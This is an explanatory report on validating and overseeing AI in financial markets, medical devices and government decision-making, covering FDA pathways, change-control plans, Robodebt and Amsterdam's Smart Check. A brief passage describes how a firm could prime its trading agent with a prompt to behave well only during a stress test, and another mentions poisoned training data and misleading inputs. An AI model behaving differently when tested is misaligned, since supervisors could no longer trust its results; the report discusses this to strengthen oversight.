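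Supervisors could do harm by failing firms whose agents lost too much in a stress test, because the easiest way to pass would be to sell before everyone else. The simulated automatic sales at a 3% loss show the harm such selling can cause. Requiring controls would be safer. For example, a firm might have to show that it can halt all its agents within seconds without waiting for an LLM to respond.

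For the market as a whole, Kohli proposes a different measure, an index that combines the agents' total trading with market volatility and an estimate of how far trades move prices. In the simulations, the index explained 56% of the variation in later agent-driven falls, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. But Kohli tested it only in versions of the model that inspired it, so it isn't ready to be used as a threshold.

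A stress test can be useful without a pass mark. The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise had none and was meant to show how firms' reactions combined. A pass mark makes more sense when a firm can act on a bad result. In the 2009 US test, supervisors told 10 of 19 large banks to raise about $75 billion in total, and the government stood ready to provide any capital they couldn't raise from investors. There is no comparable remedy for a market in which everyone's AI agents behave alike.

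Lack of data is a more serious obstacle. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* records how agents at different firms coordinate in a live market. Supervisors would need to know which orders come from agents, which models and risk rules these agents use, and how much money they control. US supervisors had to collect much of the information for their 2009 stress test specially, which is a reason to start collecting early. Firms could protect their clients by sharing only total trades, with random noise added. In Kohli's simulations, the noise made no difference to a market-wide trading limit when there were 10 million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it caused many false alarms.

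Firms might also prepare only for the test. US regulators published the full stress test that set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and rarely updated it. Both companies still met their capital requirements shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The Federal Reserve long kept parts of its own models secret, partly because banks might otherwise copy them and all make the same mistakes. But secrecy also prevents banks from pointing out errors in the models. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish them.

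A firm could prepare an AI agent for the test simply by adding a prompt instruction to hold its shares in a crisis. Supervisors could make this harder by changing the scenario every time and running the agents with the same prompts, data and permissions the firm uses in its normal business. They could also compare the results with how the agents traded in the last volatile week.

The Bank could run a small exploratory test now and set pass marks later. The best reason to delay a full test is that few firms have given agents broad autonomy, so its results would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions. In the exploratory test, the Bank could give 20 firms the same simulated market, let their agents trade in it together, and then repeat the exercise with half of the agents on different risk rules. If the price fell much further when the agents traded together than their separate results implied,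 the Bank would have found a risk that no single firm's validator could detect.

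## How medical AI is validated before and after approval

Medical AI can pass analytical and clinical validation without benefiting patients. Suppose a program measures lung nodules on scans. Analytical validation checks whether its output matches a reference, such as experienced radiologists' measurements of the same nodules. Clinical validation checks whether the results hold for the intended patients, including those with other lung diseases or scans from older machines. Clinical benefit means that patients get treated sooner, live longer or avoid harm because the hospital uses the program.

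### A tool that sped up reports but not diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial tested a tool that detects abnormalities on chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones up the radiologists' queue. The tool carried the CE mark that medical devices need in the EU, and earlier tests had found high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. Five English hospital groups switched the prioritisation on or off at random from day to day, and Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*.

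| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The CT figures include many patients without cancer, who mostly waited longer for a scan. Reports came 13 hours sooner, but the hospitals had little spare capacity to arrange the next test. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

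The LungIMPACT tool might well have met the US requirement for triage effectiveness, since it did speed up the reports.

The tool may still be useful. With only 558 cancers, the trial's results are compatible with diagnosis being up to 17% faster or 16% slower. The AI was also available on days without prioritisation, so the trial measured only the effect of reordering the queue. In 53 of the cancers, the AI had marked as abnormal an X-ray that the radiologist had called normal, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. A second look at such X-rays might help but would take a lot of work. On X-rays where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, expert reviewers confirmed only 1,306 of the AI's 7,089 nodule findings.

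### Which software is a device, and how it reaches the US market

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless Congress has excluded that type of software. A step counter sold for fitness is not a device, but the same program would be one if its maker sold it to detect heart failure.

There are three main routes to market:

- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices. The manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical data.
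- **De Novo classification** is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA's decision creates a category with rules, called special controls, that later devices of that type must also meet.
- **510(k) clearance** is for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

On 30 November 2026, the FDA formally added one such category to its regulations, for software that analyses images from a camera the patient swallows. The category's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The FDA had first applied the classification almost three years earlier, in December 2023.

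Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The predicate need not use AI, as long as it has the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers therefore do not have to repeat large studies for each small improvement. However, equivalence does not establish that either product benefits patients. If nobody checked the first triage tool's effect on time to diagnosis, a manufacturer could get a second one cleared by matching the first one's accuracy and speed.

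### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft, describes the evidence that manufacturers of AI devices should submit. The FDA put its completion on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*) and made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, October 2026). Even the final version won't be binding, so manufacturers will be free to meet the legal requirements in another way.

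The draft advises manufacturers to keep test data away from the developers and, in general, to collect them at different sites from the training data. Three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. If all the training images of diseased patients came from one scanner, a model could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease, and a test set from the same hospital would not expose the mistake.

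The FDA also wants results for subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race, disease type, hospital or equipment. Suppose a tool detects 180 of 200 tumours, or 90%. It may have found 168 of the 180 tumours imaged on new scanners but only 12 of the 20 imaged on old ones. With so few cases, the true sensitivity on old scanners could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. In the draft, the FDA expects enough patients for a firm conclusion about a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. The manufacturer would therefore have reason to collect more data on old scanners, and the label could warn users in the meantime.

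Uncertainty comes from the reference standard as well as the device. When the reference standard is clinicians' opinions, the manufacturer should report how many clinicians took part, what information they had and how often they disagreed. Where feasible, it should also check whether repeated measurements of the same patient give similar results.

The FDA assesses usability by asking whether people notice, understand and correctly apply the output. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Such a study would show whether a tool that is accurate on its own distracts its users. It ends when the doctor has interpreted the image, so it wouldn't detect the problem in LungIMPACT.

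The draft also covers monitoring after release, so that manufacturers can detect a decline in performance. It includes testing under reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use. For a skin cancer app, these changes might include poor lighting and a new phone camera.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a model even when better data are available. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specific future changes together with the original device. The agency issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version on 18 August 2025, according to The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends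 that a plan have three parts.

1. **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or supporting another camera. It also explains how often it will make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria.
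3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the planned tests will control the risks.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives an example of how a threshold works. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, but sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA left the numbers blank, so the numbers below are invented.

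The manufacturer tests each update on 1,000 episodes of instability that the developers have never seen. The original software has a sensitivity of 90%, and the allowed margin below that is 3 percentage points, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the update's sensitivity must be above 87%. To pass, the update must also significantly reduce false alarms.

| | Original | Update A | Update B |
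|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 89.5% | 88% |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | – | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| False alarms per patient per day | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Result | – | Passes | Fails |

The manufacturer can release update A without a new submission, but it has to document the change and should tell users about the new performance. Update B fails because the test can't rule out a true sensitivity below 87%, even though the measured value is higher. Nurses might still prefer B, since it removes 40% of the false alarms, and staff who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. The manufacturer could make that argument to the FDA in a new submission, but it can't release B under the plan.

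If the manufacturer released the new version anyway, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded" and could try to seize it or obtain a court order. The manufacturer is always allowed to keep the old version.

With 5,000 test episodes, the same 88% sensitivity would have passed, because the lower end of the interval would have been 87.1%. The manufacturer should therefore choose the sample size in advance. If it could keep adding cases or retesting until an update passed, a bad update would eventually get through by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data.

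In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares each update with the original device, which limits the total loss of sensitivity across updates. If it compared each update only with the previous version, using 5,000 test episodes, five updates in a row could each lose 1 percentage point of sensitivity and still pass. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%, below the 87% limit that applies when the original device is the baseline.

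A plan can't cover everything a retrained model turns out to do. In the same FDA example, a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A plan for skin cancer software might allow new smartphones that meet a minimum specification, but not a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use alone.

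### What the FDA asks about deliberate attacks

The FDA's main guidance on device cybersecurity recommends that manufacturers model the threats to a device, look for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests. Penetration test reports should describe the test's scope and methods and the testers' skills and independence. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices adds threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to produce wrong outputs.

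The guidance isn't binding, but a law Congress passed in December 2022 makes some of the underlying duties mandatory. Manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after release, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a list of the device's software components.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular attack on the model or set a maximum success rate for attacks. A manufacturer could hire penetration testers who try to break into the server but never test the model with a misleading image. In the surgical video experiments described earlier, a false label on the screen was enough to reduce accuracy sharply. A hospital that buys such software should ask whether the testers attacked the model as well as the network.

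### Clinical testing and recalls of authorised devices

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by February 2026, according to a Reuters figure cited by IntuitionLabs. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, it was unclear whether there had been a study.

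Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised. Fewer than a third reported results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age group, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients often couldn't tell from the summary whether a device would suit them. Manufacturers may have done more testing than they made public, but a buyer can't evaluate unpublished evidence without their help.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

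This is some evidence that untested devices fail more often, since more than half of all devices in the other study reported clinical testing. But the two studies define testing differently, and neither controlled which devices were tested. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may test less thoroughly, or they may sell to more hospitals, whose staff find more faults.

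Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. In the US, the term includes corrections such as software updates, so a manufacturer that looks carefully for faults may have more recalls than one that doesn't. The tool in LungIMPACT would not be recalled, because it worked as its manufacturer promised.

### Tools outside device review

Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA used to treat a program that gave a single recommendation as a device. In January 2026, it said it does not intend to enforce device requirements on such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

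This makes the doctor's review the main safeguard. A doctor can check a weight-based dose in seconds, but checking an LLM's summary of 20 studies could take an afternoon. A long list of references may formally satisfy the condition even if no one has time to read them.

The FDA revised its policy on wellness products at the same time. A wristband that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now fall outside the agency's oversight if the maker sells it only for general wellness. The maker can't claim it diagnoses high blood pressure, but some users will probably treat the readings as a diagnosis.

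Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

For now, hospitals are responsible for much of the checking. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. They advise hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, obtain the vendor's test evidence, check that a tool suits local patients, monitor it and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy or sample size. It will also be harder to follow once the federal requirement to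 supply source attributes ends later this month.

States regulate the practice of medicine, which gives them another way to admit AI. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. Becker's Hospital Review describes three stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026):

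| Patients | Physician's role | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Common errors, before they reach a patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | Less common errors, possibly after treatment has started |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Large changes in performance |

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit is about 0.6%. The last stage is a much weaker check. If the AI made a mistake in 1% of cases and a physician checked 20 a week, the sample would contain no mistakes in about four weeks out of five. This schedule may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be reckless for blood thinners. A physician's approval also does not show that the patient's skin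 improved.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a programme called AI Airlock since 2024. A small group of manufacturers works with the regulator and health service experts to find out what evidence a new kind of product should have. The second round, announced in October 2025, included seven products, among them software that writes clinical notes.

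Utah's pilot lets a company treat real patients under supervision that gradually loosens. The MHRA's AI Airlock doesn't authorize companies to sell products, and mainly helps the regulator learn how to regulate. For example, the MHRA can test a method for detecting invented statements in generated notes before it expects every manufacturer to use one. But the regulator works closely with a few selected companies, so the results may not predict how a less careful manufacturer would perform.

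The UK has also published principles for change plans, in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. They describe a plan much as the FDA does, with planned modifications and a protocol for making them. In October, US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

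### Earlier approval in exchange for later monitoring

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should regulate such devices. Its discussion paper suggests judging a device somewhat as a medical board judges a doctor, with exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The manufacturer would first run the device on standard test questions, then confirm the results by clinical methods such as a silent trial, conversations with actors playing patients, or a prospective study.

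FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It stresses that none of this is policy and that it does not address whether the agency has the necessary legal powers.

There are good arguments for requiring less evidence before approval in exchange for more afterwards. Tests before approval can't establish how a tool will perform everywhere, as the varied results of Epic's sepsis model showed. A generative model may also change so often that a two-year trial would evaluate a version nobody uses any more. If a tool does save lives, delaying it also harms patients. Regulators already accept this trade in principle. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), FDA guidance allows data collected after approval to settle some remaining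 questions about a device's effectiveness.

Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, adds that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. She also points out that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should decide in advance what performance is acceptable when outputs vary. Without such a standard, nobody can tell whether monitoring has found a problem.

The main objection is that later monitoring is often too weak to replace earlier tests. Suppose a hospital sees 48 patients a year with a certain condition, and a tool that used to miss 10% of them starts to miss 20%. The hospital investigates if it counts nine or more misses in a year, which would cause a false alarm about one year in 20. After a full year, the hospital has only a 64% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled. This assumes that the hospital learns about every miss, although some patients will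 get their diagnosis elsewhere or never get one.

Ten such hospitals would almost certainly notice if they combined their results. The FDA could therefore make early approval conditional on a shared registry, in which hospitals report outcomes by software version and the manufacturer has to publish the results. Approval could also expire after two years unless the manufacturer submits the missing evidence. Without an expiry date, the tool would stay on the market even if the monitoring never happened, and the manufacturer would have little reason to look for problems.

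The trade is much easier to defend where mistakes are visible and reversible, as with acne creams, than for a tool that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital, because people it wrongly reassures may die before anyone reviews the data.

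## How governments assess their own automated decisions

When a government automates its own decisions, it usually writes the rules, runs the system and assesses the results itself, whereas a medical regulator judges products that other people make. People who distrust the government's system can't go to a competitor, because most countries have only one tax office and one welfare system.

A public decision can be unacceptable even if the model behind it is accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts 99% of the time whether a claimant has undeclared income. If the law requires proof, the agency can't stop a payment because of a prediction. Even with proof, it normally has to give the claimant a reason, treat similar claimants alike and allow an appeal. Scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show how an agency can fail on each of these points while its software works as designed.

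### Robodebt and the missing legal authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Software compared each person's annual income from tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

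Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Under an invented but typical rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight. She owes nothing, because she had no other income while she received the benefit. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by A$400. The software therefore bills her for 13 × A$400, or A$5,200.

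The scheme used no machine learning. Its software did the division it was built to do, so verification would have found nothing wrong. Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful.

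A legal review would have stopped Robodebt if the lawyers could have blocked it. Appeals could also have exposed the fault. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging alone, but the government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court or change its method. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other claimants never learned of them. If an agency wants appeals to work as a check, it has to ask after each one it loses how many other people received the same wrong decision.

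### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefits. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole amount. In its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law and blamed the courts and parliament as well as officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

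Software was responsible for only part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a model to choose applications for manual checks, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Anyone could have caught the use of nationality by reading the list of inputs and asking for a legal justification of each. But even without that input, the families the tax authority flagged would have faced the same ruinous repayment demands. To catch that fault, a reviewer would have had to follow a sample of cases to the end and check whether the repayment was proportionate to the mistake. Appeals were little help because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019.

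### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada requires federal departments to consider such consequences before they launch a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment of a client, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision.

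For every system, departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test data and models for unintended bias, monitor results and tell clients how to challenge a decision. Other duties depend on a questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and cover areas such as the data, the algorithm and how easily someone could reverse the decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks.

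The score works as follows:

1. The department adds up its risk points.
2. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of 77, it deducts 15% from the risk score.
3. It divides the result by 169 to find the impact level.

The table gives the main duties from the directive's 2023 text, parts of which the government has since revised.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice | Final decision | Approval |
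|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | May be automatic | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | In plain language | May be automatic | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Also a public description of the system | By a person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Also a public description of the system | By a person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

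The expert may come from a university or another public body, but may also be a contractor the department pays. Instead of consulting an expert, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points for a system that helps to prioritise work on employment insurance claims. These points come from an earlier version of the questionnaire. On the current scale, the system would have 18% of the risk points (30 of 169) and 38% of the mitigation points (29 of 77), too few mitigation points for the deduction. It would stay at Level I, though the new questions might produce different points.

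Level I seems reasonable for software that only sorts work, but the order can matter to a claimant who is owed money. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, yet the department doesn't have to tell clients about the system, so they may not know to ask.

Suppose a department builds a system that recommends which claims to refuse, and the system receives 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points. The department gets no deduction, so the system scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. With one more mitigation point, the risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the system would drop to Level II. The directive would then no longer require a person to make the final decision or the department head to approve the system.

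Not knowing an answer can have the same effect, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. If the department in this example didn't know the answers to risk questions worth six points, its score would fall from 90 to 84, or just under 50%. The instruction is sensible for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for the risk questions it would be safer to assume the worst until someone finds out the answer.

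### The US rules for high-impact AI

The US government uses a single threshold instead of four levels. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that a system is high-impact if an agency bases decisions on it in certain areas, including eligibility for benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption in writing.

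Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. They test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor withholds the code and data, they can query the system or send the vendor test cases.
2. They write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
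3. They monitor the system for harm and for changes in its performance or use.
4. They train its operators.
5. They provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. They give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. They let users and the public submit feedback, also where appropriate.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must confirm each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can.

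The memorandum replaced one the Biden administration issued in 2024. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the new rules dropped requirements to notify the public in plain language and to let people opt out of some systems. An appeal is less useful to people who don't know that AI was involved.

OMB also excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans. The memorandum's minimum practices, including testing, would therefore not apply to a US copy of Robodebt, however many people it affected, although other law still would, as it did in Australia. Canada's broader definition is better for public decisions, because a claimant suffers the same loss whether the error comes from a neural network or from simple arithmetic.

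### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the systems. Before the deadline, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use were missing some of the required information about safeguards in the public 2025 inventory, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems in the same inventory. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of them and gave no information about appeals for 317. A missing answer doesn't prove that no process exists, and the total includes systems not yet in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs was responsible for 215 of the 445 systems.

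For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in every safeguard field for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency's one such system did not yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two general office assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely the basis of a decision about anyone's rights.

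The Department of Homeland Security published its update only in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had supplied earlier. It also relabelled a tool for reading licence plates as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so relabelling a system as a pilot can end an agency's duty to follow them even if the system has not changed.

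In August, the government's personnel office gave agencies another way to avoid the high-impact label. It advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision and the AI is not the decision's principal basis.

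This argument is sound only if the official's review is independent of the AI's ranking. An official who reads all 300 applications before looking at the ranking may well reach an independent conclusion, but one who reads only the ten that the AI ranked highest cannot correct a mistake about the other 290. The memorandum itself warns that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies that rely on the personnel office's advice should therefore have to show how often their officials disagree with the AI, and whether those officials find good applicants it ranked low.

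### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, examined nine government algorithms in 2022. Its auditors checked each against the same list of requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and computer security. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, unauthorised access or poor control over a supplier's work.

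The audit found that six of the nine algorithms lacked safeguards, but it did not establish that they had treated people unfairly. Nine systems are also too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government. Still, the result shows that Dutch agencies had not fixed basic problems more than a year after the benefits scandal brought down a government.

In 2024, the Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems. This second study covered far more systems than the first but relied on the organisations' own answers, whereas in the first the auditors had inspected the nine algorithms directly.

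### A bias correction that didn't last in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model. Its Smart Check system was meant to identify welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include nationality or gender, according to a 2025 report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

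In tests, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. An invented example shows the principle:

| Past investigations | Found a problem | Found no problem | Weight of each problem case | Weight of each harmless case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
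| 1,000 people with a migration background | 600 | 400 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 other people | 400 | 600 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

After reweighting, each group contributes 500 problem cases and 500 harmless ones, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among migrants as signs of a problem. In Amsterdam's tests, the correction largely removed the difference in wrongful flags.

In 2023, the city ran a three-month pilot on almost 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

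Several things could have caused the reversal. The training data covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants in general. The weights balanced the errors in the old data, but the same characteristics may have been linked differently to nationality or gender among the new applicants. Correcting errors for one group can also shift them to another. If the developers balance the results for migrants, for example, the model may rely more on a characteristic that is common among women.

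Chance may have contributed too. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women with nothing wrong in their applications, and the model flagged 80 of the men and 104 of the women. A difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. The city could have continued the pilot to get a clearer answer, but this would have meant investigating more people with a model that had shown no benefit.

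Amsterdam's experience suggests that agencies should test a bias correction on new cases even when it seems to have worked. They should also measure errors for every group they can, not only the one that the first version of the system disadvantaged.

### UK models for detecting benefit errors and fraud

DWP, the UK benefits department, also had a model that did worse in regular use than in its pilot. The model selected housing benefit claims for local councils to review. According to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian reported in 2024, 64% of the claims it marked as high-risk in the pilot had the wrong payment. In the three years after the department introduced it widely, between 34% and 37% did. Councils reviewed the claims of about 200,000 people who were receiving the right amount.

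A model that is right about a third of the time may still be much better than random checks. But a council that had planned its staffing around the pilot would have found little more than half as many errors per review as it expected.

The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, reported in 2023 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had only a limited ability to test its models for unfair effects, partly because claimants don't have to answer questions about their background. In February 2024, DWP completed an internal fairness analysis of the model for Universal Credit advances and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" connected with age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

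DWP nevertheless considered the model reasonable and proportionate, mainly because an employee makes each final decision. The US personnel office made a similar argument. DWP's argument does not account for the delay to honest claimants whom the model flags. DWP did not publish the analysis at the time, so the people it concerned could not question that judgement.

### How complete are public registers?

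To find out which systems are missing from a public register of algorithms, outsiders need a second source, such as an auditor's survey, a contract or an internal list.

Such comparisons have revealed large gaps. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit's 2024 survey found that only about 5% of the 433 AI systems, or around 20, were in the public register. UK central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since early 2024. By January 2025 they had published only 33, according to a parliamentary committee.

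OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires US agencies to list AI systems that are in development, being piloted, in use or retired, including those from vendors. Agencies reported about 3,600 systems for 2025. GAO (2026) found that the Small Business Administration, which supports small companies with loans, did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, although such requirements date from 2020. The agency already had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024, FedScoop reports, and had used machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans since 2021.

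Even a complete list can be inaccurate. In 2024, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security verify its inventory entries, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Changes in reporting also make totals a poor measure of how much AI a government uses. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mostly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

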